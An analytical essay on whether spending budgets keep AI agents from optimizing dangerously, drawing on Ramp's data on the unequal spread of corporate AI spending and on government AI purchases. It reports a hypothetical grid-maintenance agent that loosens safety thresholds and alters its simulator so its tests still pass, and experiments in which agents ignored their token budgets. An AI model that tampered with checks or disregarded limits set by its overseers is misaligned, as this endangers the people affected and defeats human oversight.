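# The biggest spenders on AI agents and the limits of budgets as a safety argument

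## Why budgets are said to restrain AI agents, and who may escape them

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. Each step uses computation that someone must pay for, and in ordinary use the payer sets a limit. Some people infer from this that agents will not pursue their goals hard enough to be dangerous. The objection is that a few buyers, among them governments, rich firms and AI companies, will pay for far more effort when they value the result highly.

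Two cases from late 2026 show how much spending on AI agents varies between buyers. The software company Salesforce allows its sales, customer success and services staff between $100 and $1,000 of AI use a month, depending on role, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). If such a cap is strictly enforced, a worker's agent stops when the allowance runs out, even if it hasn't finished its task. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran about 10,000 agents on a famous problem about fluid flow until they had a proof, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is thousands of times the largest monthly allowance per worker at Salesforce.

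### Tokens, effort and proxies

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long. A paper co-written by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, summarised in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than chatting with a model about code. Most of the cost comes from what the agent reads rather than what it writes.

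The deployer is the person or organisation that runs an agent and pays for it. A budget is the deployer's limit on tokens, time or money, and effort is the computation used on one task, whether in one long run or many parallel ones. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, or inference compute, because it is used to run a trained model rather than to train it. A deployer can buy more of it without changing the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that a shift in spending from training models to running them may profoundly affect how governments can oversee AI.

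People can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they score an agent on a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores, and Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real aim when that pressure is high. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The utility scores the agent on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

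A maximizer always seeks the best available result, while a satisficer stops at one that is good enough. A satisficing grid agent might have stopped once the number of outages was tolerable, before changing the thresholds.

### The budget argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent with a flawed goal causes a catastrophe only if it optimizes strongly for that goal.
2. Strong optimization costs money.
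3. Deployers stop paying when further gains become small.
4. So the agents that people actually deploy behave like satisficers, and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues make a formal case for premise 1. They compare an agent with two baselines. One is a policy that uses no information about the world or about what people want, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and does nothing useful or harmful. The other is a very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to suit it. They call performance catastrophic when its value to people falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. They prove that a perfect maximizer stays above the threshold only if its proxy goal carries a huge amount of information about people's real preferences. The minimum, in bits, is a term for how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, divided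 by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. That probability is tiny because any one exact future is almost unattainable, so the minimum is enormous. The proof relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others.

Their result about weaker agents is the one that the budget argument needs. They let the agent choose a probability distribution P over policies so as to maximize

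λ × (expected proxy score under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ is a uniform mix of the best uninformed policies, D measures how far P is from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is near zero, the agent stays close to the harmless default, and as λ grows, it comes closer to the perfect maximizer. However tight the limit on information, some proxy and some λ above zero leave people better off than the default would. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

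The theorem gives the budget argument only limited support, because it establishes that a good level of pressure exists but not where it lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, and they want a principled limit on optimization for that reason. A budget that a finance department set to control costs would fall below the breaking point only by luck. λ is also not a sum of money, so a spending cap holds it down only to the extent that pressure rises with spending. The practical measures that Marklund and colleagues discuss belong to training (keeping a model close to its earlier version, or ending its learning early), and a deployer who caps the bill does neither.

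Falling costs weaken premise 2. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that the results on 372 open mathematics problems that OpenAI released in October each took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. That is the range of a month's allowance at Salesforce. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the price per result was nearly eleven times higher, which a small firm could still afford. But proving a theorem is an unusually well-defined task, and the same money may not buy equally strong optimization on a messy real-world task.

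Premise 3 has plenty of everyday support. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T had all begun to cap their employees' AI use by June 2026. Simple economics also supports the premise. Suppose a deployer values success at V, effort e gives a chance p(e) of success, and each unit of effort costs c. Paying for one more unit makes sense as long as the chance it adds, multiplied by V, exceeds c. The stopping point therefore depends on V, c and the shape of p, not on whether the agent itself would settle for less.

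### Satisficing, from Herbert Simon to AI

The idea of the satisficer goes back to the American economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" of theory with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, a sensible rule is to accept the first that meets the seller's current minimum price. Another example is chess, where sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for clearly won positions instead of ranking every position, Simon cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

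Computer scientists later made this into a standard for machines. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), called an agent bounded optimal if it behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. In cognitive science, resource-rational analysis counts the time and effort of thinking against the agent's utility, so a rough shortcut can be the best choice. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that AI safety proposals have adopted the idea. The reason it gives is the difficulty of aligning AI with humans, whose own reasoning is limited, rather than a need to restrain the AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) comes closer to restraint by treating resource rationality as a basis for designing safer systems. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats budgets and decisions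 to stop as ways an agent allocates limited resources to a goal.

The closest precedent for the budget argument is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which pictured advanced AI as a collection of services. A definition on the forum LessWrong says that each service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler observed that fears about optimization usually concern open-ended objectives "pursued with weak resource constraints". He argued that competitive services have no such slack. Pressure for efficiency removes any planning the task does not need, and the optimized parts "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

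A spending cap supplies only part of what Drexler asked for. He wanted objectives bounded in space, time and scope, and a value function that penalizes side effects as well as resource use. He also thought designers could shape the system by setting their own price for computation, whatever the market price. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also recommends satisficing, with "compute budgets" among the possible caps on resource use. These are proposals about what people should build or permit, whereas the budget argument predicts that ordinary thrift will produce much the same result without anyone intending it. That prediction has to hold even for buyers who are not thrifty.

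### The objection

The reply to the budget argument also has four steps:

1. How much effort a deployer buys depends on what the result is worth to that deployer and on what it pays for computation.
2. Some deployers have tasks of enormous value to them, or get computation cheaply, or both.
3. On those tasks they go on paying long after an ordinary deployer would have stopped.
4. So their agents need not behave like satisficers, and the budget argument offers no assurance about them.

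Critics dispute premise 3 of the budget argument. They can agree that every deployer stops at some point and still deny that this point is always safe. They accept premise 1, and their objection depends on it, because if strong optimization did not make flawed goals more dangerous, it would hardly matter who bought more of it.

People face the same difficulty. Searching for the best option can take more effort than it is worth, so satisficing is obviously sensible when choosing a restaurant. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), an essay on Simon's autobiography, finds this less obvious for choosing a university and "perhaps flatly unpersuasive" where life and death are at stake. Eric Horvitz made the technical version of the point in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), where he wrote that a well-designed bounded reasoner converges on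 the fully rational answer as its resources approach completeness. Restraint that comes from scarce resources therefore disappears once they are plentiful. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expected the growing use of test-time compute to create inequality in access to AI, between those who can pay for more compute and those who cannot.

However, higher stakes do not always lead to much more effort. If each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, the worthwhile effort grows only with the logarithm of V, and a deployer with a thousand times more at stake adds a fixed amount to its spending. If each doubling of effort instead adds the same amount to the chance of success, the worthwhile effort is proportional to V, and the same deployer spends a thousand times more. The objection is far stronger in this second case, although the pattern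 must end somewhere because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

A defender can also use Drexler's point that, on a bounded task, stronger optimization means tighter constraints. For example, ten thousand agents assigned to one theorem are still working only on that theorem. I think this reply is persuasive for tasks with a clear end and a reliable check, but much less so for an instruction to increase a firm's profits or defeat a rival.

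### Limits inside the agent and outside it

An agent may stop early because it is content with enough, as the house seller is, or because someone stops paying. The first limit is inside the agent and goes wherever the model goes, but the second is external and lasts only as long as the payer keeps it, so a change of payer can suddenly remove it.

The limited evidence suggests that spending limits need to be enforced from outside the agent. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) reports experiments in which a coding agent had 50,000 tokens for each task and a running count of what remained. In over 14,000 messages, from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget, and in over 5,000 turns they never used a tool for requesting more. When the researchers forced a decision at the limit, the agent chose to continue 97% of the time if approval was the default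 and 79% of the time if the wording was neutral. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and the tasks were small software repairs in which the agent had nothing to gain by stopping. The agents did stop when they had finished a repair, but that would do little to limit spending on a task with no natural end.

External limits can also be loose. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap acts on a total known only afterwards, so it takes effect after the run that overspent has ended. Such a cap limits the monthly bill but not what a single run can spend.

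Simon had made a related distinction between "external" constraints in the environment and "internal" ones, such as the organism's own computing capacity. A chess player cannot add computing capacity for an important game, but an AI agent's deployer can rent more. Much of what was an internal constraint for Simon's player is therefore an external one for the agent that the deployer can relax.

### What "maximal effort" means

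Even the biggest spenders' agents are bounded, because no deployer has unlimited computation. OpenAI, for example, moved agents off other problems to concentrate on fluid flow. No amount of spending could produce the perfect maximizer in the proof by Marklund and colleagues, which picks the best policy with full knowledge of its environment. Maximal effort is a weaker standard, meaning effort that stops only when the task is done or when more spending no longer seems worthwhile. Such effort can be very large, but it is always finite.

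Whether effort on that scale undoes the budget argument depends on four matters of fact:

- How long is the tail, the small share of deployers or tasks with by far the highest spending? A tail at ten times the spending of the median deployer, who sits in the middle of the distribution, would be a much smaller problem than one at a million times.
- What does extra effort buy? If abilities level off early, the largest budgets mostly buy waste.
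- Does extra effort worsen an agent's conduct? The grid agent could have spent more computation on better maintenance, or on finding the next flaw in its score.
- Do safeguards grow with spending? A deployer with millions of dollars in a single run has reason to watch it closely, but may also have reason not to interrupt it.

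## How unequally money is spent on AI agents

The fullest public figures on what businesses pay for AI come from Ramp, which sells spending controls and ran the budget experiments described above. Ramp also handles corporate cards and bills, and its AI Index pools anonymous payment data from more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 9, 2026) added a measure of spending per employee. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month, about the price of one seat on a business chatbot plan. Firms in the top 10% spent $611, and firms in the top 1% spent $7,449, less than half of an engineer's typical monthly salary.

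Ramp has since published several more figures. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives the July figures below, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives the August figure and the July revision, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures.

| Reading (2026) | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June index | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,400, later revised to $7,976 |
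| August | – | – | $7,205 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

Each tier's figure is its median, so half of the firms in the top 1% spend more than the amount shown. In the June index, the median firm in the top 1% spent about 650 times as much per employee as the median firm overall, and in October about 625 times as much.

The index covers AI spending in general, which according to the trade publication TechInformed includes chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, tokens and rented AI chips. Agents probably make up much of the total, because engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, attributes that share to coding agents.

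### What the gap between the tiers implies

Economists often describe very unequal quantities, such as wealth, with a Pareto distribution. In this case it would mean that the share of firms spending more than x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α measures how quickly firms thin out as spending rises, so a smaller α means a longer tail. Two points are enough to estimate it. Between the top 10% and the top 1%, the share of firms falls tenfold while spending rises 12.2-fold (7,449 / 611), which gives

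α = ln 10 / ln 12.2 ≈ 0.92

Using medians doesn't affect this result, because the median of the top 10% falls at the top 5% mark and the median of the top 1% falls at the top 0.5% mark, which are also a factor of ten apart. The July figures as first published give 0.95, and the October figures give 0.91.

An exponent of 1 separates tails in which spending per firm rises faster than the number of firms falls from tails in which it rises more slowly. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 firms with one employee each, if each tier's figure is what a typical member spends, the top 10,000 firms spend about $6.1 million a month in total and the top 1,000 spend $7.4 million. If the pattern continued upwards, the top 100 would spend about $9.1 million and the top 10 about $11 million. These totals understate what the larger groups really spend, because the larger groups include the smaller ones. Each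 step up leaves a tenth as many firms, but each spends 12.2 times as much, so the total grows by 22%. With an exponent of 2, spending per firm would rise only 3.2-fold at each step, and the total would shrink by two thirds.

When the tail exponent is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite. In a real, finite sample, the total depends mainly on the few largest spenders who happen to be in it, and the median is almost no guide to that total. If every firm in the top 1% doubled its spending, the total might rise by more than half, but the median would not change.

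Two data points are thin evidence about the extreme tail, however, and there are signs that the pattern does not continue forever. Spending rises 54-fold from the median firm to the middle of the top 10%, which is also a tenfold fall in the share of firms, so the exponent for that step is only 0.58. The exponent therefore increases towards the top, and it may pass 1 above the highest tier that Ramp reports. If the pattern did continue, the top 10 firms in the example would also have to spend $1.1 million per employee every month, which is hard to imagine at an ordinary company.

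A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve, is more cautious because its average is finite. One with a standard deviation of 2.5 (in natural logarithms) fits the June index quite well, predicting $695 for the top 10% and $7,130 for the top 1%. On this curve, the average firm spends about $260 per employee, 23 times the median, and the top 1% account for 57% of the total if all firms are the same size. The expected spending of the largest spender depends heavily on which curve is used, but on either curve the median is a poor guide to where the money goes.

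### Who brings in the revenue

The AI companies' revenue offers a check on these estimates. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the same figure, but for enterprise revenue, which excludes consumers.

The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also reports, citing the company's prospectus, that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The research firm Sacra reports that a little over 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the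 twelve months to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one.

These figures cannot all cover the same set of customers. If Sacra's large customers, who are 0.03% of the total, supply 74% of revenue, the top 1% cannot supply just 46%. YipitData presumably leaves out most individual subscribers. The sources also disagree about the trend: The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* describes Ramp's 80% split as unchanged for three years, while YipitData's figure nearly doubled in one year.

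For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the top fraction p of customers holds a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. Ramp's figure implies an α of 1.05, Sacra's 1.04 and YipitData's 1.20. The rule that 20% of customers bring in 80% of sales corresponds to an α of about 1.16. The revenue data therefore put α slightly above 1, so the average is finite, but spending is still extremely concentrated.

Ramp uses "the top 1%" for both the firms that spend the most per employee and the firms that bring in most of the revenue, but these need not be the same firms. A startup that spends $7,449 a month on each of its five employees pays about $37,000 a month, a negligible part of Anthropic's revenue. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) estimates that Meta spends at least $50,000 a year per employee at list price. That is about $4,200 a month, well below the middle of Ramp's top tier, yet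 the paper estimates that Meta alone supplies 3–5% of Anthropic's revenue. Small firms also spend more per employee in general. TechInformed gives medians of $23 a month for firms with fewer than 25 employees and $3 for firms with 100 or more. A ranking by spending per employee will therefore miss some of the organisations with the most money to put into a single task.

Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms, so the true median is probably lower than the one in its sample. In July, 56% of them paid for AI, whereas a US Census Bureau survey, which asks about use rather than payments, found that 22% of businesses used it. Huang and colleagues put the median company's spending in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms, well below $100 per employee a year. Ramp's index also leaves out governments and AI companies' use of their own models, which may include the largest runs.

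### From a firm's bill to a single task

The budget argument depends on how much effort goes into one task, which a firm's monthly bill measures poorly. An employee who spends $7,449 in a month may have started several thousand jobs at a dollar or two each, or one job that cost the whole amount. The optimization pressure on any one goal is far greater in the second case. A large run is also possible at a firm whose average spending is modest. A firm with 1,000 employees that spends October's median of $16.32 on each spends more than $16,000 in total, and it could in principle put most of that into one task.

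The timing of AI use suggests that small jobs make up most of it. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) looked at how businesses' token use varies over the week. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14.3% of their tokens on Sundays. The Sunday share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as for ordinary card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

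This is good evidence about most spending but weak evidence about the few most expensive tasks, because a few very long runs would hardly change the Sunday share across tens of thousands of firms. An expensive task also need not run into the weekend, since a deployer can run thousands of agents in parallel and finish on a weekday.

Some of the largest bills come from companies that resell computation. Huang and colleagues say the heaviest buyers include startups whose products run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. When such a startup sells a coding assistant, its bill is the sum of many small requests from its users, each with its own limit. A startup that pays Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars might never run a single task that costs more than a few hundred dollars.

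Large bills can even come from tasks that nobody values. Early in 2026 an employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked the company's heaviest AI users. It showed that staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 280 billion of them by one person. At $1.15 per million tokens, the highest average price that Ramp recorded in 2026, that person's use would have cost around $320,000. But employees were competing for titles such as "Token Legend", and some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Amazon staff climbed a similar ranking with throwaway tasks, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Both companies had made token use a proxy for productivity, which led staff to inflate it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

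None of these sources breaks spending down by run. The nearest substitute is the variation in spending within a firm, which appears to be as wide as the variation between firms. At SemiAnalysis, the research company where Huang and colleagues work, a handful of employees spend four or five figures a day and others spend close to nothing. According to Anthropic's documentation, which they cite, developers spend an average of $150 to $250 a month on its coding agent, Claude Code, and only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day. Effort per task is therefore probably at least as unequal as spending per employee, but nobody can derive its exponent from payments data.

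### The retreat from tokenmaxxing

In the spring of 2026, technology executives treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, a fashion known as tokenmaxxing. The head of the chip maker Nvidia said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By July the fashion was losing favor, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). A consultant at Bain & Company explained the change by pointing out that $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month, more than any manager had planned for.

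Uber, the best-known case, used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Walmart also has a limit, according to Constantin. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most now impose one, at very different levels. A large aerospace and defence manufacturer allows $250 a month and a pharmaceutical company $500, while the software firm Workday and the payments firm Stripe allow about $2,000.

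Firms have also become choosier about models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable and most expensive model on the market when it went on sale, but in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp took this as a sign that firms had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. All of this supports the premise that deployers stop paying when further gains become small.

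The fall in spending at the top is weaker evidence than it appears. Ramp reported that spending per employee in the top 1% dropped 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But Ramp had first reported $7,400 for July, then raised it by 8% after late transactions came in, and it had not yet made the same correction for August. The fall between the two months' first published figures is less than 3%. Ramp also warned that the top tier is a small and volatile group and that many engineers take holidays in August. By October the figure was $10,200, up 9% from September.

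Dollars are also an unreliable measure of effort when prices are falling. The average price businesses paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Uber's $1,500 cap would buy about 1.3 billion tokens at the March price and about 2.2 billion at the September price, so a fixed cap allows more use over time even if nobody changes it. In October total spending rose by 1.65% while the price fell by 21%, which implies roughly 29% more tokens. However, the average price fell partly because firms switched to cheaper models, and a token from a weaker model may not produce as much optimization.

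Spending caps restrain an agent on a firm's most valuable task only if they apply to that task, and many seem designed not to. Uber considers requests to exceed its limit case by case. A travel-technology company gives most staff $200 a month but allows some senior people tens of thousands of dollars. At a cybersecurity firm the limit is only guidance, and an employee who exceeds it talks to a manager while the agents keep running. Most employees never come near their caps. Huang and colleagues sell forecasts of AI spending to investors and argue that worries about this spending are overblown. That is a reason to discount their predictions, but the policies they describe are specific and consistent with one another.

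Some limits are stricter, such as the aerospace manufacturer's $250 cap. Some heavy users exhausted it in four days, and at first they could not ask for more. The company also switched off Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Rules this strict stop valuable work along with trivial work. Even a flexible cap provides some safeguard, because someone has to request the extra money and someone else has to approve it. But the approver judges whether the task justifies the cost, not whether it is safe.

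A large US airline has gone furthest in tying spending to value. Its finance team budgets a percentage of each project's expected revenue for expenses, including tokens, travel and contractors. If the percentage stays the same, a project expected to earn a thousand times as much gets a thousand times the budget.

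## Why governments and rich firms pay for more effort

If an airline budgets tokens as a percentage of each project's expected revenue, its rule is exactly right for some tasks and very wasteful for others, depending on how the chance of success grows with spending. That relationship also largely determines how much more a government or a rich firm will pay than an ordinary deployer.

### The spending rule

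Let V again be the value of success to the deployer, and let c now be its total spending, which gives a chance p(c) of success. The expected gain is

V·p(c) − c

and it is largest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected value, that is, when V·p′(c) = 1. If success rises with the logarithm of spending, then

p(c) = a + b ln c

The slope of this curve is b/c, so the condition becomes bV/c = 1 and the best budget is

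c = bV

This is the airline's rule. With b = 0.05, the deployer should spend $5 on a $100 task and $5 million on a $100 million task. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 11.5 percentage points to the chance of success, so if a is 0.1, the chance is 18% for the small task and 87% for the large one. The rule stops working as p nears 1. With these numbers, success would be certain at about $66 million, the best budget for a task worth $1.3 billion. A deployer would have no reason to spend more than that, even on a more valuable task.

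The answer is very different if attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, and the deployer has to decide in advance how many to buy. The nth attempt matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) to the chance of success. The deployer should keep buying attempts until this added chance, multiplied by the value of success, V, falls below $1.

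| Value of the task | Best budget if success rises with the logarithm of spending (b = 0.05) | Best budget for independent $1 attempts at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $22 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $66 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $110 |
| $100 million | $5 million | $153 |

If attempts are independent, a hundredfold rise in the task's value justifies only about 44 more attempts. The chance that the first 153 all fail is about one in ten million, so a 154th would be worth slightly less than the dollar it costs. If the deployer can check each result before paying for the next attempt, the average bill is $10, however valuable the task.

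The length of the tail therefore depends on the shape of the returns as well as on wealth, but poor returns alone don't make it short. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord described a scaling pattern, which he called pretty bad, in which each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. If the chance of failure on a task fell this way from the first dollar, the best budget would still rise from about $5 for a $100 task to about $2.4 million for a $100 million task. More computation would always reduce the chance of failure a little, so a deployer with enough at stake would always have a reason to buy more.

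People paying for a hard task often don't know how hard it is, so to them it probably looks more like the logarithmic case. Suppose a deployer thinks the chance that one attempt succeeds could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Each tenfold increase in attempts then covers one more order of magnitude of difficulty, so the overall chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of spending. This fits a search for a new drug or an unknown software flaw better than it fits a routine repair.

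Some tasks also require spending a minimum amount, m, before an agent has any chance of success. Suppose that for a budget c above m, the chance of success is p = b ln(c/m). The best budget is still bV, but the task is worth attempting only if bV is more than about 2.7 times m. With b = 0.05 and a minimum of $10,000, the task has to be worth more than about $540,000. Below that value the deployer should spend nothing, so the typical deployer would not attempt such tasks.

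This threshold helps explain why bills can rise while tokens get cheaper. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in a June Fortune article (2026), observed that companies respond to lower prices by running more agents and automating more work. Under the logarithmic rule, a price cut leaves the best budget for an existing task at bV, but the same money buys more effort. The cut also lowers the minimum spending needed for new tasks, so they become worth attempting and add to the total bill.

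### What governments have bought so far

Governments have tasks they value at far more than $100 million, such as protecting a power grid from hackers or finding an enemy's missile launchers. If the logarithmic rule held for these tasks, the budgets for them would be enormous. The publicly available figures, nearly all American, show large commitments but surprisingly little use.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Each $200 million ceiling covers a whole programme of prototypes, so it doesn't show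 what the department would pay for one result.

Later agreements put the models on classified networks. OpenAI announced one on February 28, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had signed by the start of May (DefenseScoop, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over the company's demand for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

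The best figures on actual use come from the air war against Iran that began the same February. Military staffs planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that the system helped with strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days and its use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day, roughly 45 times the earlier peak. Some later accounts give this peak as the daily average for the whole war. In a court statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put Maven's use on the top-secret network at nearly two billion tokens a day, according to C4ISRNET (2026).

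Twenty billion tokens is a small amount for a technology company. At Ramp's peak price of $1.15 per million, they would cost $23,000. Meta's staff used about a hundred times as many on an average day, based on the dashboard total that SemiAnalysis reported. Meta's heaviest user averaged more than nine billion a day, over four times Maven's daily use on the top-secret network. Even if every token on the peak day had gone into choosing and planning strikes, and that day had an average number of targets, Maven would have used about 58 million tokens per target, at a cost of $67.

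The Pentagon surely values a successful strike at more than a few hundred dollars, so something other than the strike's value must have kept the effort down. Secure computing may have been scarce, or more computation may soon stop helping with bounded jobs like summarising reports and matching aircraft to targets. The token counts may also leave out some of the work, because Maven began as software for spotting objects in drone video. Military computing probably costs more than Ramp's average, too. The published figures don't break down use by task, so the largest single run on a military network could be far above the average.

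A cap on tokens can stop government work, as the Army found in 2026. It announced unlimited tokens in May, but by mid-June the shared pool was empty and limits were back, according to *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (Suhy, 2026). Suhy, the technology chief at a defence contractor, notes that the limit applied equally to someone tidying slides and someone whose analysis would shape a decision on new equipment. Engineers at the Army's research command were among those who had to cut back.

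The reported size of the Army's token pool is hard to believe. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* describes an annual pack of 100 million tokens on a platform called Ask Sage, with about 200,000 a month for each user. That would supply about 40 people for a year and cost roughly $100 at the prices businesses pay. Either the Army had many such packs or the figure is wrong. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* gives the contract's ceiling as $49 million over five years. That is less than $10 million a year, and some companies spend more than that in a month.

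Suhy's remedy is to set limits by type of work. Routine drafting would have a cap, critical analysis would have none, and a protected reserve would be available in a crisis. This would be better management than an equal limit for everyone, but it would remove the limit from the tasks where the budget argument most depends on one.

### Intelligence, science and cyber defence

The intelligence agencies' effort per task is unknown. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a classified schedule of authorizations, so even the amounts for whole programmes are secret. The only large figure to emerge in 2026 is a $9 billion White House request for computing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials feared that a chip shortage was delaying the agencies' testing and use of new models. The agencies value AI for sifting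 huge amounts of material, for example to find intercepted messages that analysts overlooked. One such message can be very valuable, and nobody knows in advance how many remain. These conditions are close to those in which returns are logarithmic.

National laboratories are another likely source of large runs. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has run OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told congressional leaders in a letter that this was an exception because the government has so few comparable machines. Lehane also asks for public investment in computing that would run models like OpenAI's, so the company has an interest in describing a shortage. Lehane does not say how much computation any single project used.

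A government that owns its computer also pays only for electricity when it does an extra run, though other work may have to wait. If the machine would otherwise be idle, the cost of effort is close to zero, so the best amount of effort is larger. AI companies that run their own models are in a similar position.

On cyber defence, Lehane writes that OpenAI saw a sharp jump between model generations in the ability both to threaten critical infrastructure and to defend it. The company gives approved defenders access to its most advanced cyber models. A defender who has found a hundred flaws cannot be sure that none remain, and an attacker needs only one, so a defender who expects an attack has reason to keep searching for as long as the attacker might. How much any government spends on one such search is also unknown.

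Planned systems are much larger than anything in use. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for supercomputers and related infrastructure called AI Arsenal, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). If the whole sum went into machines that lasted five years, a task that occupied 1% of them for a year would use about $60 million of computing. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive, the White House also promises secure facilities to run future systems "at scale".

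Congress must still approve any request, however, and in late November it had yet to settle defence spending for fiscal 2027 (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, describes a separate problem for everyday AI software. Military commands mostly buy it from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war drained those accounts. An $87.6 billion emergency request in June contained no dedicated money for the software that the president's directives required. Lackey's firm sells such software, but the basic point is sound. An agency can value a task very highly and still have no budget line that pays for more effort on it.

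### Large bills at rich firms

Private firms have run up larger token bills than any government has disclosed. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes one employee who spent more than $150,000 in a month and an Nvidia executive whose research team spends more on AI than on salaries. Leaked material obtained by 404 Media shows that one company's AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month.

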